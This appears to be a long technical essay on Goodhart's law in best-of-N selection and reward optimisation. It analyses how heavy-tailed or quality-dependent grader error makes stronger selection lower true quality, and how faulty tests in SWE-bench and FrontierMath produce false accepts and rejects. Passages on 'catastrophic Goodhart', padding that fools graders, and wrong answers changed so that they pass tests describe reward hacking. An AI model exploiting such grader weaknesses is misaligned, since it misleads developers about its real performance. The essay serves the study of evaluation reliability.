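Under normal error, quality approaches the ceiling so slowly that the limit says little about practice. Suppose that quality is continuous and that its density near the ceiling is proportional to (v_max − v)^β. (This β describes the shape of the quality distribution and has nothing to do with a KL penalty.) It is 0 if outputs are spread evenly up to the ceiling and larger if the best outputs are scarce. For large N, Gui and colleagues find that the winner falls short of the ceiling by about

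(β + 1)·σ_X / √(2 log N).

Halving the shortfall therefore requires quadrupling the logarithm of N, which means raising N to the fourth power. A developer who used 16 draws would need about 65,000 to halve the shortfall. With σ_X = 0.05 and β = 0, the formula gives a shortfall of 0.013 for a thousand draws and still nearly 0.010 for a million. Making the grader more precise is usually more effective than drawing more samples, since the shortfall is directly proportional to σ_X.

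When answers are either right or wrong, the error rate under normal noise falls faster, roughly as exp(−√(2 log N)/σ_X), but still more slowly than any negative power of N.

With exponential tails, a few draws are enough to get close to the plateau. After N draws, the distance from it is at most the full range of quality multiplied by p^N, where p is the chance that a score lies below the point where the plateau begins. In the Laplace example p is 0.54, so sixteen draws come within a hundredth of a percentage point of the 98.5% plateau, and further draws add almost nothing.

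El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive the height of the plateau when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the notation used here it is

e^(1/b)/(e^(1/b) − 1) − b.

If b is 0.1, selection can raise average quality from 0.50 to at most 0.90, and keeping only the top tenth of outputs is enough to reach that limit. If b is 1, so that typical errors are as large as the whole range of quality, the limit is 0.58.

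Under heavy tails, what remains of the gain after the peak is about

(ν + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/ν)·σ_V² / s_N,

where Γ is the gamma function and s_N is the size of error that occurs once in N draws. Since s_N grows like N^(1/ν), the gain shrinks like N^(−1/ν). With three degrees of freedom, eight times as many draws halve it. The heavier the tail, the sooner the winner owes its place to a freak error and the sooner the gain disappears.

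For Student's t errors, the position of the peak depends mainly on the degrees of freedom, ν. When half the answers are correct, exact calculations by Gui and colleagues give a best N of 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the error hardly changes these values and mostly lowers the peak. So if a grader is accurate on average but its error has a heavy tail, the best N can be only a few dozen draws, well within the range developers use.

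The same paper checks the theory by simulation. Candidates' quality was uniformly distributed, the correlation between score and quality ran from 0.5 to 0.95, and N went up to 512, with 20,000 sets of candidates for each combination. The selected candidate's quality rose throughout with normal error and never clearly fell with Laplace error. With Student's t error and six or fewer degrees of freedom, it rose and then fell at all six correlations. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. At that point the factor N^(−1/ν) is 0.81, compared with 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom. The results confirm the mathematics and the practical range of N, but they don't show that real graders behave this way, because the simulated errors were independent by construction.

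A higher correlation between score and quality moved the peak to a larger N and made the decline milder, but quality still eventually fell. Correlation describes the bulk of the scores, while what happens at extreme scores depends on the tail of the error, so a developer can raise the correlation without changing the tail.

A heavy tail can also be too rare to notice. Suppose a grader's errors are normal except on one output in 10,000, where a fault makes them heavy-tailed. The overall error is then heavy-tailed, because almost all of the most extreme scores come from the fault, and the winner's average quality must eventually return to the pool average as the number of draws grows. But with a hundred draws, the fault can change that average quality by at most 1% of the full range. The rarer the fault, the more draws it takes for quality to fall, and no test on a pool of limited size can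 rule out a fall in a larger pool.

Gui and colleagues recommend examining the tail directly by taking answers known to be wrong and plotting the logarithm of the fraction that score above each level. The curve bends steadily downwards if the tail is light, is straight if the tail is exponential, and flattens out if the tail is heavy. This method requires enough wrong answers to populate the tail, and they become harder to collect as a model improves.

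### Why the worst outputs can score highest

When the error is heavy-tailed, score and quality can be negatively correlated among the outputs that pass a high threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this with a power law whose density falls like x^(−k). An error that exceeds some value x does so by x/(k − 2) on average. This excess is proportional to x, so the larger the value an error must exceed, the more it exceeds it by on average.

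Suppose k is 3.5, the threshold is 3, and quality ranges from 0 to 1. A perfect output needs an error of at least 2 to pass, and those that pass score 4.33 on average. A worthless output needs an error of at least 3, and those that pass score 5 on average. Worthless outputs are therefore less likely to pass, but those that do tend to score higher. As the threshold rises, the correlation between quality and score among passing outputs returns towards zero, because the scores eventually don't distinguish good outputs from worthless ones at all.

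El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outputs, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. For ρ = 0.9, the minimum is nearly half. This rule seems far too cautious, even for one of their own examples, in which the error follows a power law with k = 3.5 and quality is uniform. Direct calculation for that example at ρ = 0.9 shows that average quality is highest when the developer keeps about the top 10%. The best cut-off depends on the tail, so it can't be determined from the correlation alone.

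They could not prove a result for log-normal error, but in their numerical calculations quality surprisingly rose, fell and then rose again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable. The hazard-slope theorem implies that a second rise could not last, because ψ goes to zero for log-normal error and quality must end at the pool average. ψ also rises once and then falls, which makes even a temporary second rise unlikely, so the one they found seems more likely to be a numerical artefact.

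### What changes when quality has no ceiling

Without a ceiling, quality has a tail too, and if the error is heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Kwa and colleagues prove a negative result: as the threshold t rises without limit, the average quality of the outputs that pass returns to the pool average if two conditions hold. First, the error must be subexponential. This property is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and it means that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. Second, the tail of quality must be lighter than the tail of the error by more than a factor of t.

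The proof divides the outputs that pass into four groups by their quality. Outputs of very low quality are rare and need even larger errors to pass, so they contribute almost nothing. For outputs of ordinary quality, the error's tail is so flat near t that all have nearly the same chance of passing, so selection leaves their average quality unchanged. Outputs with both a fairly large quality and a fairly large error are too rare to matter, because a high sum is more likely to come from one extreme value than from two moderate ones. The last group is outputs whose quality is itself close to t, and the second condition makes these too rare to affect the average.

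That condition includes the "factor of t" because these last outputs, though rare, are extremely good. Suppose quality and error both follow power laws, and quality's tail is lighter by only a factor of √t. At a high threshold t, almost every output that passes does so because of error. Only about 1/√t of the passing outputs are genuinely good, but each of those has a quality of about t, so together they add about √t to the average. Stronger selection therefore keeps raising average quality, even though most of the selected outputs are flukes.

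If quality has the heavier tail by a sufficient margin, the same theorem applies with the roles of quality and error exchanged. Nearly all of an extreme score then reflects real quality, and the average error of the selected outputs returns to the average over all outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a corresponding pattern when quality and error both follow power laws: the correlation among top scorers tends to one when quality has the heavier tail and falls below zero when error does.

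Kwa and colleagues give a positive counterpart for light-tailed error. If quality has no upper limit, and the chance of an error above t + 1 divided by the chance of an error above t goes to zero as t grows, then the average quality of the selected outputs grows without limit as selection gets stronger. This is true even if quality has a much lighter tail than the error.

Neither theorem covers exponential error, because it isn't subexponential and its ratio settles at a constant instead of going to zero. The exponential weighting can be used instead in simple cases. If quality is normal, weighting it by e^(v/b) raises its mean by σ_V²/b, so the gain from selection levels off at that amount even without a ceiling.

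No output can have quality above v_max, so quality has no tail there and automatically meets the condition that its tail be lighter than the error's. There are no rare, brilliant outputs to raise the average, as there could be in an open-ended field. If the error is heavy-tailed, strong enough selection therefore always ends up favoring error over quality. In a search for start-ups or research ideas, value may have a heavy tail of its own, so selection with the same grader could still improve quality. The ceiling matters less when the error is light-tailed. Selection still raises quality as far as it can go, but that is now only slightly above where it began.

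### The same result in the study of outliers

Statisticians worked out the core of this decades earlier while studying how to treat measurements that disagree sharply with everything else. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti in 1961. Dennis Lindley first analysed it in 1968, and Philip Dawid (1973), Bruce Hill (1974) and Anthony O'Hagan (1979) developed a formal theory. According to *Hellinger Distance and Bayesian Non-Parametrics* (2013), Dawid gave conditions under which an expectation updated on an extreme observation tends back to its value before the update. O'Hagan generalised the result and introduced the concept of outlier-proneness.

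This is the heavy-tailed case of the theorem, with the score as the observation and the pool as the prior. These statisticians saw the result as an advantage, because someone who models measurement errors with a heavy-tailed distribution will automatically disregard a reading that is too extreme to believe. Andrade and O'Hagan (2011) note that light-tailed models don't offer this protection. Someone who assumes normal errors will move the estimate a long way towards the extreme reading.

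The statistician uses the score to estimate something and can discount it, while best-of-N always keeps the output with the highest score. A developer who knew the error's distribution could instead calculate the expected quality of each output from its score and keep the best. In the Student's t example at its usual scale, an answer that scored 2 would then beat one that scored 20, because answers that score 2 are right 96.5% of the time and those that score 20 are right 91.7% of the time. Extra draws would never hurt under this rule, because the developer could always ignore them. Applying the normal model's straight-line shrinkage would still select the highest score, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

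The older theory also covers the opposite conflict, in which the prior is wrong. As Gagnon explains, reliable data override a heavy-tailed prior when the two conflict. This corresponds to the case in which quality has a heavier tail than the error, so an extremely high score is best explained by an extremely good output. Near a ceiling, that explanation is ruled out because no output can be that good.

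## When stronger selection lowers true quality

When a grader's error is independent of quality, selecting too hard can lose the gains of moderate selection, but *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that it can't do worse than picking an output at random. This guarantee is strong near the ceiling because the pool average is already high. In the late-stage pool used earlier, outputs average 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, so selection can gain at most 0.06, and selecting too hard can lose at most that much. The realistic loss is smaller, because best-of-sixteen with normal error gained only 0.013 in that pool. Falling back to the pool average would lose that gain, compared with a gain of 0.25 early in development. Near the ceiling, a noise share close to 100% can therefore occur with almost no loss of quality, provided the error is independent.

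### The dispute over the word "catastrophic"

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, called the return of true quality to the pool average under heavy-tailed error "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that a catastrophe should be much worse than average, while this outcome only puts the developer back at the start. The reader worried that an AI company could take the theorem as proof that even the worst case is harmless, and press ahead.

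The authors replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing its skill at one task after training on another. Such a network doesn't do much worse than chance at the first task either. They also questioned whether the starting point is harmless. If alignment training adds no true utility, the model is no better aligned than the pretrained one, which could be a disaster for a very capable system. Kwa and colleagues kept the name in their later paper and defined it as high reward with no more utility than the base model.

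The reader's argument is stronger for a model near its ceiling, because the second reply depends on the unselected output being bad, and most unselected outputs near the ceiling are good. If the gain from selection disappears there, little is wasted except computing time.

### Four grades of severity

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) draw finer distinctions in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. As they raise the threshold towards the maximum score, they track the average quality of the outputs that pass and the correlation between those outputs' scores and quality.

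| Grade | Correlation among passing outputs | Average quality of passing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to the maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to the maximum |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | No condition | Falls to the minimum |

With independent normal error, the score gradually stops distinguishing among the top outputs as selection gets stronger, but their average quality still rises towards the ceiling. Laplace and Student's t errors are both classed as weak.

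The weak grade is too broad to be very useful near a ceiling. In the pool where 90% of answers are right, it covers both the Laplace grader, which kept most of its gain and ended with 98.5% right, and the Student's t grader, which lost all of its gain and ended with 90%. A grader that ended with 50% right would also count as weak, because the strong grade requires quality to fall to the minimum. None of the four definitions refers to the pool average, the threshold that matters most to a developer because selection does harm below it.

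### Errors that are largest on bad outputs

The proof that selection can't do worse than a random pick assumes that outputs with any given error are as good, on average, as the rest of the pool. If error depends on true quality, the outputs with the largest errors may come mostly from the worst part of the pool, and the proof no longer applies. Near the ceiling, selection can then lose much more than it can gain. With a pool average of 0.94, it can gain at most 0.06, but it can lose up to 0.94 if the pool contains a few worthless outputs.

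Stronger selection can lower true quality even when the grader is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero at every level of quality. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs such a case, in which the average quality of the selected outputs falls without limit. Bad outputs get large errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, and the size of these errors grows very quickly as quality falls. Selection removes the half of the terrible outputs with negative errors, but the half with positive errors take the top places. The average can fall without limit only if quality has no lower bound.

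Kwa and Thomas explained that they stopped at the pool average because expected quality can't fall below it when error is independent of quality, and because they couldn't think of a simple assumption about dependence that would produce a worse result. Gui and colleagues later found one, in which the error is still normal and unbiased but its standard deviation, σ(v), varies with quality v. Suppose that σ(v) is continuous and is largest at a single quality level v*, which occurs in the pool. Expected quality then approaches v* as the score rises, and the quality of the best-of-N winner approaches v* as N grows. If v* is below the pool average, strong enough selection does worse on average than a random pick.

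The reason lies in how well each quality level explains an extreme score u. The log-likelihood of u for an output of quality v is

−u²/(2σ(v)²) + u·v/σ(v)² + smaller terms.

The first term grows like u² and depends on quality only through the spread of the error, while the term that directly favors high quality grows only like u. The first term cancels when all outputs have the same error spread, so the outputs most likely to get an extreme score are those with the highest quality. If the spread differs between outputs, the first term eventually outweighs the others as u grows, and an extreme score most likely comes from the outputs with the largest error spread.

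As before, 90% of the answers in the pool are right. One grader gives right answers an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and wrong answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other grader has the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.5 for both right and wrong answers. All errors are normally distributed. The table gives the chance that the best-of-N winner is right.

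| N | Erratic on wrong answers only | Equally erratic on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 16 | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 93.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 66% | Over 99.9% |

By ordinary standards, the first grader is better. It is more accurate on nine answers in ten and just as accurate on the rest, and it scores a right answer above a wrong one 97.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the second grader. But its scores for right answers cluster tightly around 1, so very few of them can match a wrong answer that scores 1.5 by chance. With a little under 200 draws, the top-scoring answer is already no more likely to be right than one picked at random. The second grader gives some right answers high scores by chance too, and because right answers are more numerous and have a higher average score, one of them nearly always comes out on top.

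Averaging repeated grades fixes this if the noise is independent each time. With four marks per answer, both standard deviations halve, and the answer the first grader scores highest out of a thousand is right more than 99.9% of the time. The theorem still holds for the averaged scores, but the decline now begins at values of N too large to be used in practice.

Gui and colleagues repeated their simulations with normal noise whose standard deviation depended on the output's quality. Quality was spread evenly around 0, from −1.73 to 1.73. In half of the tests, the standard deviation was about 7.4 times as large for the best output as for the worst, and in the other half the ratio was reversed. When the best outputs had the largest errors, the selected output's quality was highest at N = 512, the largest value tested, at all six correlations between score and quality. When the worst outputs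 had the largest errors, it rose and then fell at four of the six correlations, peaking at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 for correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

Quality fell by between 0.600 and 1.939 from these peaks. The largest drop must have taken it below the pool average, because no output was more than 1.73 above that average. The smaller drops may not have done so by N = 512, although the theorem implies that they eventually would. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, no decline appeared within 512 draws. In one of the tests where quality declined, the grader still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so a grader can score fairly well on a ranking benchmark and still have this problem.

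The effect of selection depends on which outputs have the widest error spread. Gui and colleagues also tested errors proportional to the size of V. In their symmetric pool, these errors were equally large at both extremes, so selection favoured the best outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, proportional errors would be largest for the best work and would help selection. In general, strong selection favours the outputs whose errors have the heaviest tail. If the tails are equally heavy, it favours those with the widest spread, and if the spreads are also equal, those with the highest quality. For instance, if wrong answers have heavier-tailed errors than right ones, strong selection ends up with wrong answers even if the right ones have a wider spread.

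### More accurate marks for good work

Kwa and Thomas had hoped for a more general result that required only that the error be light-tailed at every level of quality, whether or not it was independent of quality. Kwa then found a counterexample. In it, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, the error is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The grader scores all other outputs exactly. If the error had this same distribution for every output, expected quality would rise by 0.2 for each extra point of score, without limit. In the counterexample it doesn't, because almost all very high scores come from outputs of near-average quality with large positive errors.

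As the selected score rises, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches 1, not the pool average of 0 as Kwa thought. Within the noisy band, the error is normal with the same spread everywhere, so outputs with extreme scores tend to come from the top of the band. At a score of 10, expected quality is about 0.56, compared with 2 under independent error. The benefit of selection therefore shrinks but doesn't vanish, and the lesson Kwa drew from the example still holds. Selection with independent light-tailed error works partly because the grader overrates excellent outputs as often and as much as mediocre ones. When the grader makes no errors on excellent outputs, they lose the overestimates that would have kept them on top.

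Kwa and Thomas suggest that very good plans might sometimes be easier to evaluate, and give the example of formal proofs, which a computer can check efficiently. A proof checker is safe because it also rejects wrong proofs reliably, but a grader that recognises good work easily and is erratic about bad work has the same pattern of errors as the first grader in the table. Kwa and Thomas also give a reason to expect larger errors on better plans, which is that more ambitious plans have larger effects and are harder to judge. If ambitious plans can turn out either very well or very badly, scores could be noisiest for both the best and the worst outputs.

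### When quality and error pull in opposite directions

Error can also depend on quality through its average. Suppose the grader tends to overrate the worse outputs and underrate the better ones, and that quality and error are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected quality of an output with score u is then

m + [(σ_V² + ρσ_Vσ_X) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2ρσ_Vσ_X)]·(u − ū),

where ū is the average score. The denominator is the variance of the scores and is always positive. The numerator becomes negative, and a higher score means lower expected quality, when

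ρ < −σ_V/σ_X.

Early in development, with a quality spread of 0.15 and an error spread of 0.05, stronger selection could lower true quality only if the correlation between quality and error were below −3, which is impossible. In the late-stage pool, with spreads of 0.02 and 0.05, any correlation below −0.4 is enough. At ρ = −0.6, best-of-sixteen lowers average quality by 0.009, whereas with independent error it would raise it by 0.013. Best-of-a-thousand lowers it by 0.016. No amount of selection is safe in this pool, because quality falls from the second draw onwards. In the early pool, a correlation of −0.6 leaves the gain from best-of-sixteen at about 0.25, the same as with independent error.

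The reversal condition follows directly from the joint normal formula, but Majka and El-Mhamdi don't state it. Their lemma gives the same fraction for outputs above a high threshold, assuming that quality varies more than error. Under that assumption −σ_V/σ_X is below −1, so no correlation can be low enough to cause a reversal. They conclude that when quality and error are normal, dependence between them changes only the size of the outcome, not its kind. That is correct for a developing model, but the assumption excludes pools near the ceiling. Their finding that a negative covariance raises the expected quality at a given high score also depends on this assumption. When error has the larger variance, a negative covariance lowers the expected quality.

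The numerator in this condition is the covariance between quality and score, so selection lowers quality exactly when scores correlate negatively with quality in the pool. This requires the grader to give higher scores for something that makes the outputs worse. Compressing the scale isn't enough. A grader that moves every mark halfway towards the average overrates poor work and underrates good work, but it still puts outputs in the right order.

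A grader's bias toward length could have this effect. Suppose a grader gives long answers slightly higher scores, and padding makes answers slightly worse. Early on, answers differ mostly in whether they solve the problem, and the scores reflect that. Near the ceiling, almost every answer solves it, and the remaining differences come largely from padding. The grader can then rank answers backwards, even though it ranked the early ones well. To detect this, a developer has to compare scores with trusted judgements on the current model's outputs, because the grader would look accurate on an older, more varied pool. The threshold of −0.4 depends on how the score and quality scales are aligned, but the sign of the correlation between score and quality doesn't.

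### A coupling in which lighter tails look worse

When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on quality, they can produce the strong form of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi give quality an exponential distribution with mean 1 and no ceiling. Every error X is at least η, and the density of errors falls like x^(−k). For an output of quality v, (X/η)^(k−1) − 1 is exponential with mean 1/v, so the outputs closest to worthless tend to receive the largest errors. The average quality of outputs scoring above u is then about (η/u)^(k−1), which goes to zero, the lowest possible quality, as u rises.

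A larger k makes the tail lighter and this average fall faster. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the average quality of the selected outputs is about 10⁻⁴ if k is 3 and 10⁻⁸ if k is 5. This seems to contradict what independent error suggests about tails, and Majka and El-Mhamdi present it as a sign of how much the coupling matters.

The contradiction comes mostly from holding the threshold fixed. When k is 3, about one output in 10,000 scores above 100, but when k is 5, only one in 100 million does, so the second developer is selecting far more strictly. In both cases, the average quality of the selected outputs is about equal to the fraction that pass, so two developers who keep the same tiny fraction get equally bad results whatever the tail.

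With less extreme selection, the lighter tail gives much higher average quality. If a developer keeps one output in 4,400, average quality is about 5.6 when k is 5 and about 0.0002 when k is 3, because with the lighter tail more than half of the outputs that pass are genuinely excellent. A pool near a ceiling has no such outputs to raise the average. The example therefore proves that dependent error can drive quality to its minimum, but it gives no reason to prefer a grader with heavier tails.

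### How plausible is independent error?

A reviewer of Kwa and Thomas's post praised the use of mathematics but thought the independence assumption made the model too artificial for most purposes. The reviewer argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a measure that works in familiar situations stops working in others. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. An expert will usually judge a research proposal soundly, unless it contains manipulation more skilful than any human could manage. The reviewer didn't expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

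Kwa and Thomas had already written that V and X would not be independent in practice. They defended independence as a reasonable first model because different features of an output drive the two quantities. Some features raise the rating by making a plan better, while others, such as sophisticated vocabulary or an optimistic tone, raise it without improving the plan. They expected the very largest errors to come from tricks that barely change V. When another reader pressed them, they also admitted that they had proved the independent case partly because it was easier.

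This defence is more convincing for best-of-N than for the reviewer's examples. Sixteen answers that one model writes to one question are unlikely to include a superhuman manipulation, and the grader is judging the kind of work it normally judges. But the defence addresses only whether the average error changes with quality. It gives no reason to expect errors to be equally variable on good and bad answers, and the table of right and wrong answers shows that unequal variability alone can do harm. The tricks may not be neutral either, since padding an answer or overstating its certainty makes it somewhat worse.

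The objection also weakens some of the results more than others. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), a later post in the same series, drops the independence assumption, which it describes as probably the weakest part of the earlier work. Even without that assumption, if the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach arbitrarily high scores while being no better than it was before training. But the result that light-tailed error leads to real improvement still requires independence, as does the guarantee that selection never does worse than the pool average. Doubts about independence are therefore a reason to be more cautious about strong selection than a model assuming independence would suggest, except where the noisiest scores fall on the best outputs.

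### Where the regressional label stops fitting

Manheim and Garrabrant describe over-optimisation as using a metric until further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful". Their regressional variant clearly covers independent error, including heavy-tailed error, because the score differs from the goal only by chance when the error is independent.

Unequal noise is a borderline case between the regressional and extremal variants. The developer is still selecting for luck, and averaging away the fresh noise still helps, but the relationship between score and quality reverses among the highest scores, as in the extremal variant. The regressional label no longer fits when quality and error are negatively correlated strongly enough to reverse the ranking. The cause is then a grader preference that recurs every time, and removing the fresh noise would make selection more harmful because the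 scores would reflect that preference more consistently.

Error that is independent of true quality cannot make the average quality of selected outputs fall below the pool average. If the selected outputs are reliably worse than random picks from the same pool, as Gui and colleagues found with several graders of computer code, then the error depends on quality, whatever the shape of its tail, and something other than ordinary regressional Goodhart is involved.

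## Pass/fail graders and capped scores

A test suite passes or fails an answer, and a judge who marks out of ten can give at most ten. Neither can make the arbitrarily large errors that matter so much under strong selection in the additive model, and their errors depend on true quality.

### False accepts and false rejects

Let V be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let U be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The error X = U − V is +1 when the grader passes a wrong answer (a false accept), −1 when it fails a correct one (a false reject) and 0 otherwise. Error can therefore only lower the score of a correct answer and only raise the score of a wrong one. If every answer is correct, there are no false accepts to offset the false rejects, so the pass rate is 100% minus the false-reject rate.

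Suppose a test suite rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If a share p of a model's answers are correct, the pass rate is

0.98p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.68p.

| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 64% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Share of failing answers that are correct | 3% | 35% | 74% |
| Share of passing answers that are correct | 76.6% | 98.4% | 99.7% |
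| Noise share when picking a passing answer | 26% | 37% | 74% |

The score can rise only if failing answers start to pass. When half the answers are correct, nearly all the failures are wrong answers. When 99% are correct, about three in four failures are correct answers that the test suite rejected by mistake. The suite rejects correct answers at the same rate in both cases, but in the second there are far fewer wrong answers to reject.

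The pass rate overstates true accuracy when accuracy is 50% and understates it when accuracy is 99%. The two agree at 93.75%, where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. A developer who compared the two only around that point would find an almost perfect match and could conclude that the suite hardly ever errs.

The noise share in the last row equals the share of passing answers that are wrong plus the share of failing answers that are correct. False accepts make up most of it at 50%, and false rejects nearly all at 99%.

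### More samples or more tests

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3. If 95% of answers are correct, the odds rise from 19:1 to about 62:1, which gives the 98.4% in the table. A developer who draws several answers and keeps any one that passes reaches 98.2% accuracy with two draws and 98.4% with three. Further draws don't raise accuracy because they make it more likely that some answer passes but don't help distinguish correct passing answers from wrong ones.

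Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse with more draws only if average quality falls somewhere as the score rises, when answers with the same score are grouped together. A pass/fail grader creates only two groups, so more draws won't lower accuracy on a question if passing answers are correct more often than failing ones.

Adding a different test suite can make a passing answer more likely to be correct, which drawing more samples can't do. If the second suite has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes independently, an answer that passes both is correct with odds of about 203 to 1, or a probability of 99.5%. However, the two suites together reject 4% of correct answers. Rerunning the first suite doesn't help if it makes the same errors each time.

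The plateau at 98.4% also depends on every question being equally easy. On a question that the model answers correctly only 5% of the time, the same suite passes a third of the answers, and 85% of those are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers a developer who keeps resampling until some code passes its unit tests, with a penalty for a false accept. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. Returns diminish quickly and can turn negative. If the penalty is large enough relative to the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero.

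A test suite's false-accept rate depends on the kind of wrong answers a model writes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicates an earlier finding on three coding benchmarks: a model's false-positive rate correlates strongly with its accuracy on a single attempt. A developer should therefore measure the rate again for each new model.

### Three ways for the score to rise

When 95% of answers are correct, the score is 5.4 points below its maximum. Different changes in the model's answers can close that gap, but only one of them makes the answers more accurate.

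| Change in the answers | Most it can add to the score | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More answers are correct | 3.4 points | Rises by up to 5 points |
| Correct answers change to suit a faulty test | 1.9 points | None |
| Wrong answers change so that they pass | 3.5 points | None |

Each added point of accuracy raises the score by only 0.68 points, because 30% of the wrong answers the model replaces with correct ones were already passing. The maximum gains in the table overlap, because a failing wrong answer can start to pass either by becoming correct or by staying wrong in a way the tests miss.

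A rise from 94.6% to 96.5% could come from any of these changes, and the developer has to read some of the newly passing answers to find out which. A correct answer that changes to match a faulty test is the least harmful case, since the user still gets working code, perhaps with an odd function name. But the developer may then wrongly conclude that the model has become more capable.

### Audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

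The 2% in the example is an invented figure, and recent audits of well-known benchmarks suggest that it is too low for hard tasks.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from real open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests determine whether the change passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI judged 59.4% of the 138 to have serious faults in the tests or the description.

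In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a valid solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out. One of these tasks came from a code change that fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

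OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and audited it in July 2026. By then the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

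FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts to test AI. A program checks each answer against a key and gives it one point or none. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported on 12 June that Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. These errors did not necessarily all cause correct answers to fail. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcement, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar.

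| Benchmark | Tasks in the audit | How the auditors chose them | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | A strong model often failed them | 59.4% of the 138, or 16.4% of all 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, with close review of 286 | An automated filter flagged the 286 | 27.4% or 34.1% of all 731 |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | The whole set | 42% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI reviewed, which a model kept failing, and not SWE-bench Verified as a whole. Reviewing those tasks is a sensible way to find false rejects, but it can't reveal false accepts. The SWE-bench Pro filter used tests and model attempts as well as failures, and it found some tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The agents gave this label to 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers picked it as the main fault in 9.4%. These shares differ by more than a factor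 of two, so the number of false accepts is much less certain than the total number of broken tasks.

An audit that corrects only false rejects can make a benchmark less accurate. In the worked example at 95% correct, the pass rate is 94.6% because false rejects and false accepts nearly cancel. If an auditor reads every failing answer and restores the correct ones, the pass rate rises to 96.5%, which overstates accuracy by 1.5 points because the auditor did not check the passing answers.

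Even a random sample can mislead if the reviewers miss errors. An earlier Epoch AI description of FrontierMath reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 5% of problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI later assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered cautious. Models had collectively solved 57% of the problems by then, so on that assumption faulty problems made up at most a quarter of the unsolved 43%. If a third of all problems had fatal errors and models had solved few of those, faulty problems made up as much as three-quarters of the unsolved ones.

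Graders that reject correct answers lower the strongest models' scores most, because a model can lose points this way only on problems it solves. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has a small example. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in the grader for one of the hardest problems and regraded the answers from earlier runs. Only GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved it. In a set of about 50 problems, one false reject lowers a score by about two percentage points, so the fault had narrowed those models' lead over models that got the problem wrong.

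### Scores above the level that correct work could reach

If a grader rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, accuracy can be recovered from the pass rate s as

p = (s − a) / (1 − f − a).

In the example, (0.946 − 0.30)/0.68 gives 95%. Near the ceiling, this estimate is much more sensitive to f than to a. If the suite rejected 4% of correct answers instead of 2%, a pass rate of 94.6% would imply an accuracy of 97.9%. If it accepted 20% of wrong answers instead of 30%, the estimate would rise only to 95.6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's performance with a more elaborate method that includes both error rates and allows the judge to be less reliable on some kinds of output than on others.

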